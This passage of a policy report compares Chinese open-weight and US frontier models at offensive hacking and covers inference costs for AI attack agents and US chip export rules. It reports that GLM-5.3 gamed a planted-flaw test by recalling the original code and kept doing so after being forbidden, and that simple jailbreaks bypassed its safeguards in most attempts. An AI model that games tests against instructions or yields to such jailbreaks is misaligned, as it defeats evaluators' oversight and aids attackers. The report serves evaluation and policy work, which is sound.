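| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber ranges | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

In its own tests of open models released between January and September 2025, UK AISI had found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. The figures for the ranges are weaker evidence because there are few ranges and it is hard to tell why a model gets stuck on one. For example, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled, either because the next step was too hard or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

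American results are similar. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months earlier, solved 73.5%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2 as equal to Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months, and to GPT-5.2 in general ability, a lag of six. CAISI also estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind overall, and Lyptus Research estimated that the earlier GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind in hacking.

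Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of it a week later. K3 reached 32% of the possible achievements on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026) and an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). It didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models managed it on 20 on average. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading models, and it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts.

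So in July, no tested Chinese model matched Mythos Preview. K3 was closer on network attacks than on exploits but was below the April threshold on both.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to work on safeguards and gave selected security partners access first. The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Z.ai's own figures, reported by the journalists Baptista and Chen.

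| Model | Released | ExploitBench score | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 21–24% | government tests |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32% | government test |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 41% | government test |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 54% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57% | government test |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 78% | Z.ai |

If these numbers are comparable, GLM-5.3 had almost reached Mythos Preview's score four months after Anthropic announced that model. They probably are roughly comparable, since Z.ai's figure for Mythos 5 is close to the average that the two governments measured for the top American models. A developer's own score still deserves some suspicion, but an outside evaluator, Japan's AI safety institute, judged GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超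 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

Anthropic's researchers reached a blunter conclusion in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They say that Anthropic had expected other developers to build models that could write sophisticated exploits by themselves, and that "those models have now arrived". An alarming Chinese model helps Anthropic's case for tighter chip controls, but it is also awkward for the company to admit that a rival caught up with its showpiece within five months.

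The security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 less capable. It gave the model thirteen attack scenarios based on real incidents, in which each stage depends on the one before. The model completed three at least once (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). That was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model, though *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

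Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and its weights in November. UK AISI had said in July that it would test K3 in the same way as GLM-5.2 once the weights were out. On 8 December it published results for K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, on three new network ranges with better defences than "The Last Ones". UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the lag was four to five months, and UK AISI says that the gap has "broadly held" since July.

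One of the new ranges, "Doing Life", imitates a small company that has followed basic security advice. Every machine runs antivirus software, weaker login methods are disabled, and the machines sign their traffic so that an attacker can't easily tamper with it (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5*). Neither model finished the hardest range.

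Ten attempts are too few to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction, since a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could have a true success rate of anything from about 7% to 65%. The test does rule out the kind of difference that existed in spring, when the best open models got a third of the way through an easier network.

### Did the November forecast come true?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) forecast that America's adversaries would have Mythos-level capability by November 2026 or sooner, and this essentially happened. By early November, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which is close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. K3.1 Pro, which matches Mythos Preview's successor at attacking networks, was out or about to be. An adversary government can use each model for what it does best.

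However, no published result shows a single Chinese model matching Mythos Preview on both "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench. The best exploit score comes from Z.ai, and no one has published how often GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution. If the model earned its score mostly from lesser achievements, it could still be well short of Mythos Preview, which achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 to 21 flaws. But even if these doubts are justified, the forecast was probably wrong by a few months at most.

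A Chinese company claimed to have matched Mythos much earlier. In June, Zhou Hongyi, chief executive of the security company Qihoo 360, presented a system called Tulongfeng as a "Chinese version of Mythos". *China claims to have developed AI ‘cyber nuclear weapon’* (Titcomb, 2026) reports that Zhou conceded it was weaker than Mythos by itself but said it was equivalent when combined with the company's other tools. The claim is not absurd, because Zhou was comparing how well the systems discover vulnerabilities, and a good scaffold around an ordinary model can achieve a lot at that task. But no outside test of Tulongfeng seems to exist, and nothing in the announcement shows that it can write exploits as Mythos does. The United States blacklisted 360 in 2020 over alleged military links, so if the system is as good as Zhou says, Chinese state hackers could presumably use it.

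### Why a few months can be a large gap

How much a four-month lag matters depends on how fast the leading developers are advancing. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February and Mythos Preview in April. In Anthropic's Firefox experiment, Mythos Preview wrote about ninety times as many working exploits as Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6 in June, four months after that model came out, but it still lacked nearly all of the ability that had alarmed people in April.

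CAISI's scale can be used to estimate roughly how much a time lag lowers a developer's success rate. It combines results from many tasks into one score, on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If the leaders gain 400 points a year, a follower six months behind scores 200 points lower, which divides its odds by about 3.2. On a kind of task that the leaders solve half the time, the follower then succeeds 24% of the time. If the leaders gain 800 points a year, a follower six months behind solves the same kind of task 9% of the time.

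The gap is even wider for whole attacks because they have many steps. If an attack requires five such steps, each independent of the others, the leader in the slower case succeeds once in 32 attempts and the follower once in about 1,250. This may partly explain why K3 earned a third of ExploitBench's achievements without ever taking control of the program.

Sudden jumps also make the lag harder to predict. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index, and according to the summary on jc-aiwiki, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, an ordinary leading model would have reached the same level in November 2026, and a follower four to seven months behind it would have done so between March and June 2027. UK AISI warned in July that its measured lag didn't predict whether open models would repeat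 the spring's jumps. Open models repeated them well before March 2027, with GLM-5.3 coming close to Mythos Preview on exploits in August.

This suggests that a jump by the leaders does not give defenders more time than usual. The companies that got Mythos Preview from Anthropic had about five months to fix their software before Fasano and colleagues declared the head start over.

### What the tests miss

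Several flaws in the tests may make Chinese models look weaker than they are. UK AISI says its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly, because it didn't tune the tools or instructions to suit them. K3 also uses a lot of tokens, so the 100-million-token limit may have stopped it before it reached its best result. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 matched current American models in tests by two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, which is clearly better than either government found. The companies may be better at getting good results from a model on their own kind of work, or their tests may be too easy to separate the models.

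Benchmarks that are too easy can hide how far apart models are. Mythos Preview gets nearly everything right on Cybench and CyberGym, so these benchmarks can't show how far ahead of other models it is. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5, and someone who looked only at that score would conclude that Z.ai had caught up. Epoch AI found that older benchmarks also hid most of the difference between two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and that newer ones revealed it.

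Memorised code can also inflate scores. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which makes a planted change much easier to spot. When Irregular forbade this in a separate test, the model repeatedly did it anyway. Such recall doesn't help against unfamiliar software. But Irregular has seen American models do the same, so it isn't clear that recall distorts the comparison between countries much. CAISI did find a warning sign in programming, where GLM-5.2 was significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on an unpublished test, although Z.ai ranks GLM-5.2 above Opus 4.7 on standard tests.

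The tests also compare models in a form that most attackers can't get. Criminals who pay for a Claude subscription get the safeguarded version, not the one the government testers used. Those who download GLM-5.3 get a model whose safeguards Fasano and colleagues bypassed in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. For somebody without special access, an open Chinese model may therefore already be the most capable hacking model available, even if it trails by months in the tests.

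Finally, outsiders may not have tested the best models on either side. UK AISI notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model, and American labs have their models for some time before releasing them. Moonshot also has at least one stronger model. It removed material about hacking from the training of K3.1 Pro, its released model, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking test, while a similar version trained without this filtering scored 90.5%. Chinese state agencies may have their own models or may have trained public ones further. The published lag is between public Chinese models and American models that testers were allowed to see, so the lag between the best private models could be longer or shorter.

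In October China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. If Chinese labs respond by publishing weaker models, the measured lag will grow even if their private models keep up.

### Is compute the reason for the lag?

If compute alone decided how far behind a developer was, the Chinese labs should be further behind than they are. Suppose that the leaders quadruple their training compute each year and that everyone gets three times as much out of each FLOP. The leaders' effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A follower that trains with 1/R of the leaders' compute, using equally good algorithms, is behind by

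L = log R / log 12 years.

Kimi K3 may have taken 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a fiftieth of the forum estimate for Mythos Preview. That difference gives a lag of 19 months. If the estimate for Mythos is ten times too high, the lag falls to 8 months. With Scher's much faster catch-up rates, which include the benefit of copying, the original estimate gives a lag of 9 to 11 months. The best Chinese models have actually been four to seven months behind.

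So the followers are closer than their compute alone would put them, and distillation may be one reason. A White House memorandum of 23 April said that models distilled without permission don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer reliably true, and gave the hacking skill of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. Another possible reason is that after April every lab knew a language model could be trained to write browser exploits.

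GLM-5.3 is the most informative case because Z.ai changed so little. It has the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "every gain comes from post-training". Z.ai called the resulting hacking skills "emergent", but it had also let the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. The ExploitBench score rose from under 25% to 54% in two months without new pre-training, so the size of GLM-5.2's pre-training run was not the main limit on its ability to write exploits.

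The Decoder suggested that K3 was poor at exploits because its developers had copied a model that refuses to write them. Even if that is right, a lab can get around the problem by training its model on exploits, which seems to have taken Z.ai very little time.

Moonshot's filtering provides a second comparison, in which compute presumably changed little. When Moonshot removed data and practice tasks about hacking, the share of the internal test that the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%. A lab's priorities can therefore substantially change how far behind it appears to be. They may also explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro is worse at hacking than GLM-5.2, although DeepSeek probably used more compute for pre-training.

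Labs with plenty of chips also lag behind one another. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using nearly 50% more compute than Anthropic. Yet GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead of the trend on Epoch's index, while Mythos Preview was seven months ahead. The uncertainty intervals overlap, but the central estimates put OpenAI four or five months behind Anthropic the following spring. That is about as far as Z.ai was behind the frontier in June on UK AISI's narrow tasks, so a shortage of compute isn't necessary to explain a lag of that length.

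Lack of talent is an even less likely explanation. China has many good AI researchers, and a lab that can more than double its model's exploit score in two months evidently employs skilled ones. They may have less experience running very large clusters, but few of them have had the chance to do so.

Compute still matters in ways these comparisons don't capture. Post-training on many long practice attempts also takes a lot of chip time, and Z.ai hasn't published how much it used for GLM-5.3. Moonshot's training compute appears to have grown about eightfold between Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K3 a year later, compared with four- or fivefold growth for the leaders, so extra compute may be one reason the lag shrank. The American labs, which paid for most of the exploratory research, were also first every time.

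Having less compute is probably a large part of why the Chinese labs are behind, but it explains little about how small the gap is. This is partly a guess, because nobody has observed a Chinese lab with as many chips as Anthropic. With that many, a Chinese lab might close the remaining gap of four or five months, or get ahead. With fewer chips than was the case, training K3 would have been difficult, but Z.ai could still have made much of the improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 on a fairly modest cluster.

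## Does using such a model for attacks also take scarce compute?

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to train it but still needs chips to run it, and running twice as many copies takes about twice as many chips. So a lab can train a model like Mythos and still have too few chips to use it widely, particularly if paying customers already use most of them. Patel was making this point when he told Huang that a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand, and ChinaTalk agreed. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Heelan (2026) expects that the number of tokens a state or criminal group can process will soon limit its hacking more than the number of hackers it employs.

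### What do more tokens buy?

A hacking agent uses tokens to read code, run tools, plan and recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised models' success rates by roughly the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million.

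AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the leading models have an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert about 2 hours if they can use 2.5 million tokens, or about 14 hours if they can use 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI's rule of thumb is that an agent needs millions of tokens for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. Billions looks high for hacking, since "The Last Ones" represents half a working week and models have finished it within 100 million tokens.

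Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, found a similar effect. It used 291 tasks, and ten offensive security professionals calibrated how long they take, according to Clark's *Import AI 452* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had an even chance of completing 3.1-hour tasks with 2 million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of the extra tokens. An unsigned summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, indicates that Lyptus re-ran only the tasks that the model had failed. If so, the model got a second try at its failures but kept its lucky successes, and some of the gain would have appeared without extra tokens.

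IAPS reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on AISI's cyber ranges by up to 59%. No model has finished "The Last Ones", one of these ranges, with less than 30 million tokens. With 100 million, GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, as did the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. It also completed 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial systems, which no model had solved before.

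Giving a model more tokens doesn't improve its results indefinitely. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that all ten models with results on narrow hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. But the newer Mythos Preview levelled off on "The Last Ones" before it reached 100 million, so its failed runs had presumably hit a problem that more tokens couldn't solve.

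### What does one attempt cost?

In April 2026, Breunig's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* put the price of one attempt by Mythos Preview to complete "The Last Ones" at $12,500. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* points out that this figure charges every token at the price of output, the text that a model writes. Most of the tokens in such a run are input, because the agent's software resends the history of the attack to the model at each step. The server can reuse most of the work it has already done on that history, and developers charge much less for input processed this way.

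UK AISI gives far lower prices for a run of 100 million tokens, at about $85 on Opus 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, so a run with the same mix of tokens would cost about $425. With 3 successes in 10 runs, each completed attack would cost roughly $1,400, or $700 with the newer version.

V4 Pro got less far on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its low price may not help with harder work. On easier work it saves a lot of money. For tasks that both V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) also found that a cheap model can do much better with a larger budget per attempt. DeepSeek's V4 Flash solved 76% of the Cybench hacking puzzles with up to $0.80 per attempt and 86% with up to $2.10, while GPT-5.5 solved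 94%. V4 Flash used seven times as many tool calls as GPT-5.5 to reach 86%.

### A thousand chips for a day

Developers rarely publish how fast their models run on a given number of chips, but the prices allow a rough estimate. At $2 per chip-hour, 1,000 H100s cost $48,000 a day. If the price of a run equals the cost of the chip time behind it, those chips could do this many runs:

| Model | Price of a 100-million-token run | Runs per day | Average steps on "The Last Ones" |
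|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (first version) | $425 (estimate) | 110 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | 560 | 16 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | 1,040 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | 40,000 | fewer than Sonnet 4.5 |

Prices normally include a profit, so the chips could probably do more runs than this, unless a developer is selling below cost. For V4 Pro, we can also estimate the number from the computation each run needs. At two operations per active parameter per token, a run of 100 million tokens takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 3.4 hours on one H100 at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed. The chips could then do 7,000 runs a day if the server reused none of its earlier work. Reuse could plausibly explain why the estimate from prices is higher.

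With the first Mythos Preview, 1,000 chips could complete about 30 attacks like "The Last Ones" every day. Those 1,000 chips are half a percent of the number in the forum estimate for training the model. They don't need to be in one cluster, because each agent works separately. Nvidia's H20s, which are poor for training but good for serving models, would suit this work.

Running Patel's million hackers, however, could take a lot of scarce compute. In Heelan's hardest experiment, an agent running GPT-5.2 used 50 million tokens in just over three hours and cost about $50, or $16 an hour, which is enough to rent eight H100s. A thousand such agents working around the clock would need at most about 8,000 H100s. A million would need up to 8 million, nearly three times what China has at home and abroad. At V4 Pro's price, a million agents would need only about 100,000 H100s.

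So Patel is right that compute limits how many AI hackers a country can run at once, at least with an expensive model. But fewer chips can do the same work over a longer time, so the limit matters most to an attacker in a hurry.

### One intrusion, a crime wave, or all the world's software

A single intrusion takes very little compute. At 8 bits per parameter, the 700 billion parameters of GLM-5.3 fit on about ten H100s, which together cost $20 an hour to rent. At the speed of Heelan's agent, an attack of 100 million tokens would take around six hours and cost $120. Many attackers don't need to rent chips, because they can pay to use a model over the internet. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hacking puzzles that novices found very difficult even with eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025. People with no security expertise can now solve all of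 them with an AI agent.

The risk of getting caught is mostly what limits a single intrusion. Heelan notes that attackers can look for a flaw and test an exploit on their own machines as often as they like, but inside someone else's network one wrong move can end the operation. Using more tokens doesn't give them another try. "The Last Ones" has no defenders, so the gains from larger token budgets there may be a poor guide to well-guarded networks.

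A criminal group that doesn't care which companies it robs can spend even less on each. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Using the extra 48 million tokens on the same target adds 0.25 successes on average, while using them on 24 new targets adds 1.2, so the group does better by giving up early and moving on. At GLM-5.2's price, 2 million tokens for each of 10,000 companies would cost about $9,000. Even 100 million for each would cost only $460,000, or ten days on 1,000 H100s.

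Real companies may be much harder to break into than these figures suggest, but attacks this cheap can be worthwhile even if very few succeed. IAPS cites a single attacker who reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government organisations in early 2026 and compromised hundreds of servers in under two months. A group running such attacks would probably run out of ways to turn access into money, or lose its accounts with AI companies, long before it ran out of chips.

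Compute matters much more to a state that wants to search all widely used software for flaws. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost nearly $20,000. Doing the same for 10,000 programs would cost about $200 million, enough to pay for about 11,400 H100s for a year, and China can easily spare that many. To finish in a month, the state would need about 137,000 H100s, more than any known site in China has, though it could split the work among several sites. It would have to repeat the search as programs change and models improve, and programs without public source code would probably cost more to search.

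### Does a state need that many flaws?

IAPS argues that compute gives a state strategic and operational advantages. If many groups can find the same software flaws, a stockpile of them loses value. A state with plenty of compute could instead train and run specialised systems that find new flaws on demand in the software a target uses. More compute also makes an attack more likely to succeed, because the state can keep probing a well-defended network until it finds a way in.

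But attackers may need only a few good flaws. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the think tank CNAS, notes that defenders have to protect everything while attackers "need only succeed once". IAPS's own figures support this, since attackers actively exploited only about 1% of the more than 48,000 flaws added to the main public catalogue in 2025. A single flaw in a widely used component, like the one in Log4j in 2021, can put millions of systems at risk.

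The reply is convincing for a state that wants to cause damage somewhere. It is weaker for one that wants to stay inside particular well-defended networks for years, because defenders keep fixing flaws and the state needs new ones. Even then, each extra chip adds less than the one before. Ten times as much compute on the same target is a little over three doublings, which would add about 18 percentage points to the success rate in AISI's example. The advantage IAPS describes is therefore real, but probably much smaller than the difference in chips.

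### Defenders need tokens too

Software companies can run the same searches and fix what they find. Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), concluded from AISI's results that a system is secure only if its defenders use more tokens to look for exploits than attackers will.

Outspending the attacker may not be enough, though. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, all equally hard to find, and the defenders find and fix 95 of them. An attacker who then searches just as hard will on average find nearly all of the remaining five. If every token has the same chance of finding any given flaw, the defenders have to spend about 50% more than the attacker before the attacker can expect to find fewer than one.

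Defenders also have an advantage because they can search for vulnerabilities before they release the software, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. They don't need the best model to start. When AISI tried several leading models on its own systems, all of them found something worth patching.

Small defenders have much less to spend. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to the organisations with access to Mythos Preview, whose launch partners are mostly large technology companies. It also committed $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. IAPS doubts that independent researchers will spend thousands of dollars on finding bugs for projects that pay them little or nothing. *Tipping the Scales* lists the growing cost of running the best models among the developments that could favour attackers.

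Detecting intruders seems to depend less on compute. Kassianik and his co-authors asked models to investigate two simulated incidents, a defaced website and a ransomware attack, by searching the victim's logs. Doubling V4 Flash's budget raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 94% and cost about 31 cents per attempt at a question. The logs and answers have been public for years, so the models may have remembered some of them. If these results carry over to real incidents, an organisation with little money can afford good AI investigators, and a richer one can't get much better results just by spending more.

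Compute also does little to speed up the slowest part of defence, which is installing patches. IAPS cites a survey of 150 industrial operators in which only 15% applied patches at least monthly. The average time from the disclosure of a flaw to its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. Attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was, so they can skip the search that takes a lot of compute. When well-equipped defenders find more flaws, attackers with few chips therefore have more flaws to exploit, and organisations that patch late may be in more danger than before.

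## What do the export controls restrict, and what gets around them?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued its first broad rules on AI chips on 7 October 2022. It wanted to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own for military use.

Nvidia kept selling to China by designing chips that fell outside the rules. The 2022 rules covered chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, which had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS stopped using connection speed as a criterion and tightened the limits on computing power, which ruled out the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is slow enough to fall below the 2023 limits.

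Separate controls cover what a country needs to make chips. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's summary of a December 2024 rule, counts eight new and eight revised entries on the control list, covering high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking machines, and related software and technology. The rule also extended the jurisdiction the US claims over goods made abroad with American technology. These controls limit how many AI chips China can make, but they don't stop it from buying finished ones.

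In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the chip controls and added the first control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Industry and allied governments protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

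### How the rules count computing power

The current rules state their main limits in total processing performance (TPP). To calculate it, take the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, and multiply by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so

TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

(Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which relies on a shortcut for data with many zeros. TPP ignores the shortcut.) The chip is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so 989 × 16 gives the same answer. The formula doesn't include memory, so the H200, which is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, has the same TPP even though it is better at running large models.

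| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips that add up to 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 15,800 | 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,900 | 570 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 5,000 | about 40,000 | 300 |

### The H200 rule of January 2026

On 15 January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to send some of these chips to China or Macau, and it now decides case by case (Federal Register, 2026). The change applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The TPP limit is just above the MI325X's TPP and far below the B200's.

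The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the exporter has to certify that:

- the sale won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity away from them
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed 50% of its shipments to American customers
- the buyer will check its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely
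- an independent American laboratory will test the chips in the United States before they leave

The laboratory may test a sample from each batch. The exporter also has to list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries.

The relaxation covers only chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a subsidiary in Malaysia, BIS's default is still to refuse. Beijing, as described earlier, instead wanted Chinese companies to use Nvidia chips only abroad.

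Few H200s seem to have reached China under this rule. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from them by April, and its latest forecast assumes no data centre sales to China, though it could have delivered some over the summer. BIS has apparently granted licences, since Rhodium Group's December 2026 study *Recursive Self-Denial* includes a rollback of them in one of its scenarios. But the buyer's government can still discourage a licensed sale.

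### The remote access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia that it wasn't allowed to import. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, this was legal because BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, since the customer never receives the machine. BIS confirmed this view in 2014.

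The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to change this on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. (The administration now officially uses "super intelligence" to mean "artificial intelligence".) A Council on Foreign Relations fellow says in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written.

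The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption" among the uses of AI that the rule is meant to hinder. Anyone who sends an advanced AI chip to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide significant compute to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The rule depends on where the customer comes from, so it also covers data centres in friendly countries.

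"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 760 H100s, which is far too few to train a model like Mythos. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia are about 120 times the limit. A provider can't avoid the limit by spreading chips over several buildings, because the rule counts linked data centres together. According to Morrison Foerster, "linked" means networked to share resources and balance workloads as one system.

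The rule still applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, whoever makes the change needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase. A supplier also can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign server. Other American export rules can exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small amount of American content, but that exception doesn't apply here.

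Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide on licences case by case. The control exempts recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. ByteDance may benefit most from this exemption, because TikTok depends on such a system. The same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, so a provider that relies on the exemption will have to know what its customer is running.

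Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not the buyer has Chinese customers, because BIS thinks the risk that chips will be passed on is higher there. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements.

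The rule makes it harder for chip designers in countries subject to licence requirements to have advanced chips made abroad. Contract manufacturers already had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled data centre chip unless a trusted party showed otherwise, and the rule removes some of the ways to show this. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export classification for model weights.

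### Where the November rule is weak

BIS can usually act only if the supplier has "knowledge" of the Chinese customer. Under American export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is very probable, and a supplier can't avoid responsibility by deliberately not asking. But a supplier that asks sensible questions and is told convincing lies may not have broken the rule.

It's also unclear whose chips count towards the limit. Morrison Foerster refers to compute provided to "companies", while Wiley's alert refers to "an entity". If BIS adds up all the Chinese customers at a site, a large data centre could hardly serve them without a licence. If it counts each customer separately, ten Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s in the same building. They couldn't legally pool the chips for one training run, but the provider would have to notice if they did. Morrison Foerster suggests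 that companies consider commenting on the threshold and how chips are added up. BIS accepts comments until 19 January.

Existing chips are another difficulty, because export controls normally apply when somebody ships or transfers something, and chips already in a Malaysian data centre may never move again. Under the rule, a provider that doesn't get a licence within the 90 days will "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so to one that plans to earn what it can from the chips it has. The rule also refers to overseas data centres, so chips that never leave the United States seem to be outside it, even if the customer is Chinese.

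The licensing policy is also stricter about Chinese companies owning chips abroad than renting them. If a Chinese company wants to own advanced chips in Malaysia, BIS refuses the licence by default, but if a Malaysian company wants to buy the same chips and rent them to the Chinese one, BIS decides case by case. Chinese companies' access to rented chips therefore depends partly on how readily BIS grants these licences.

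### How much got through?

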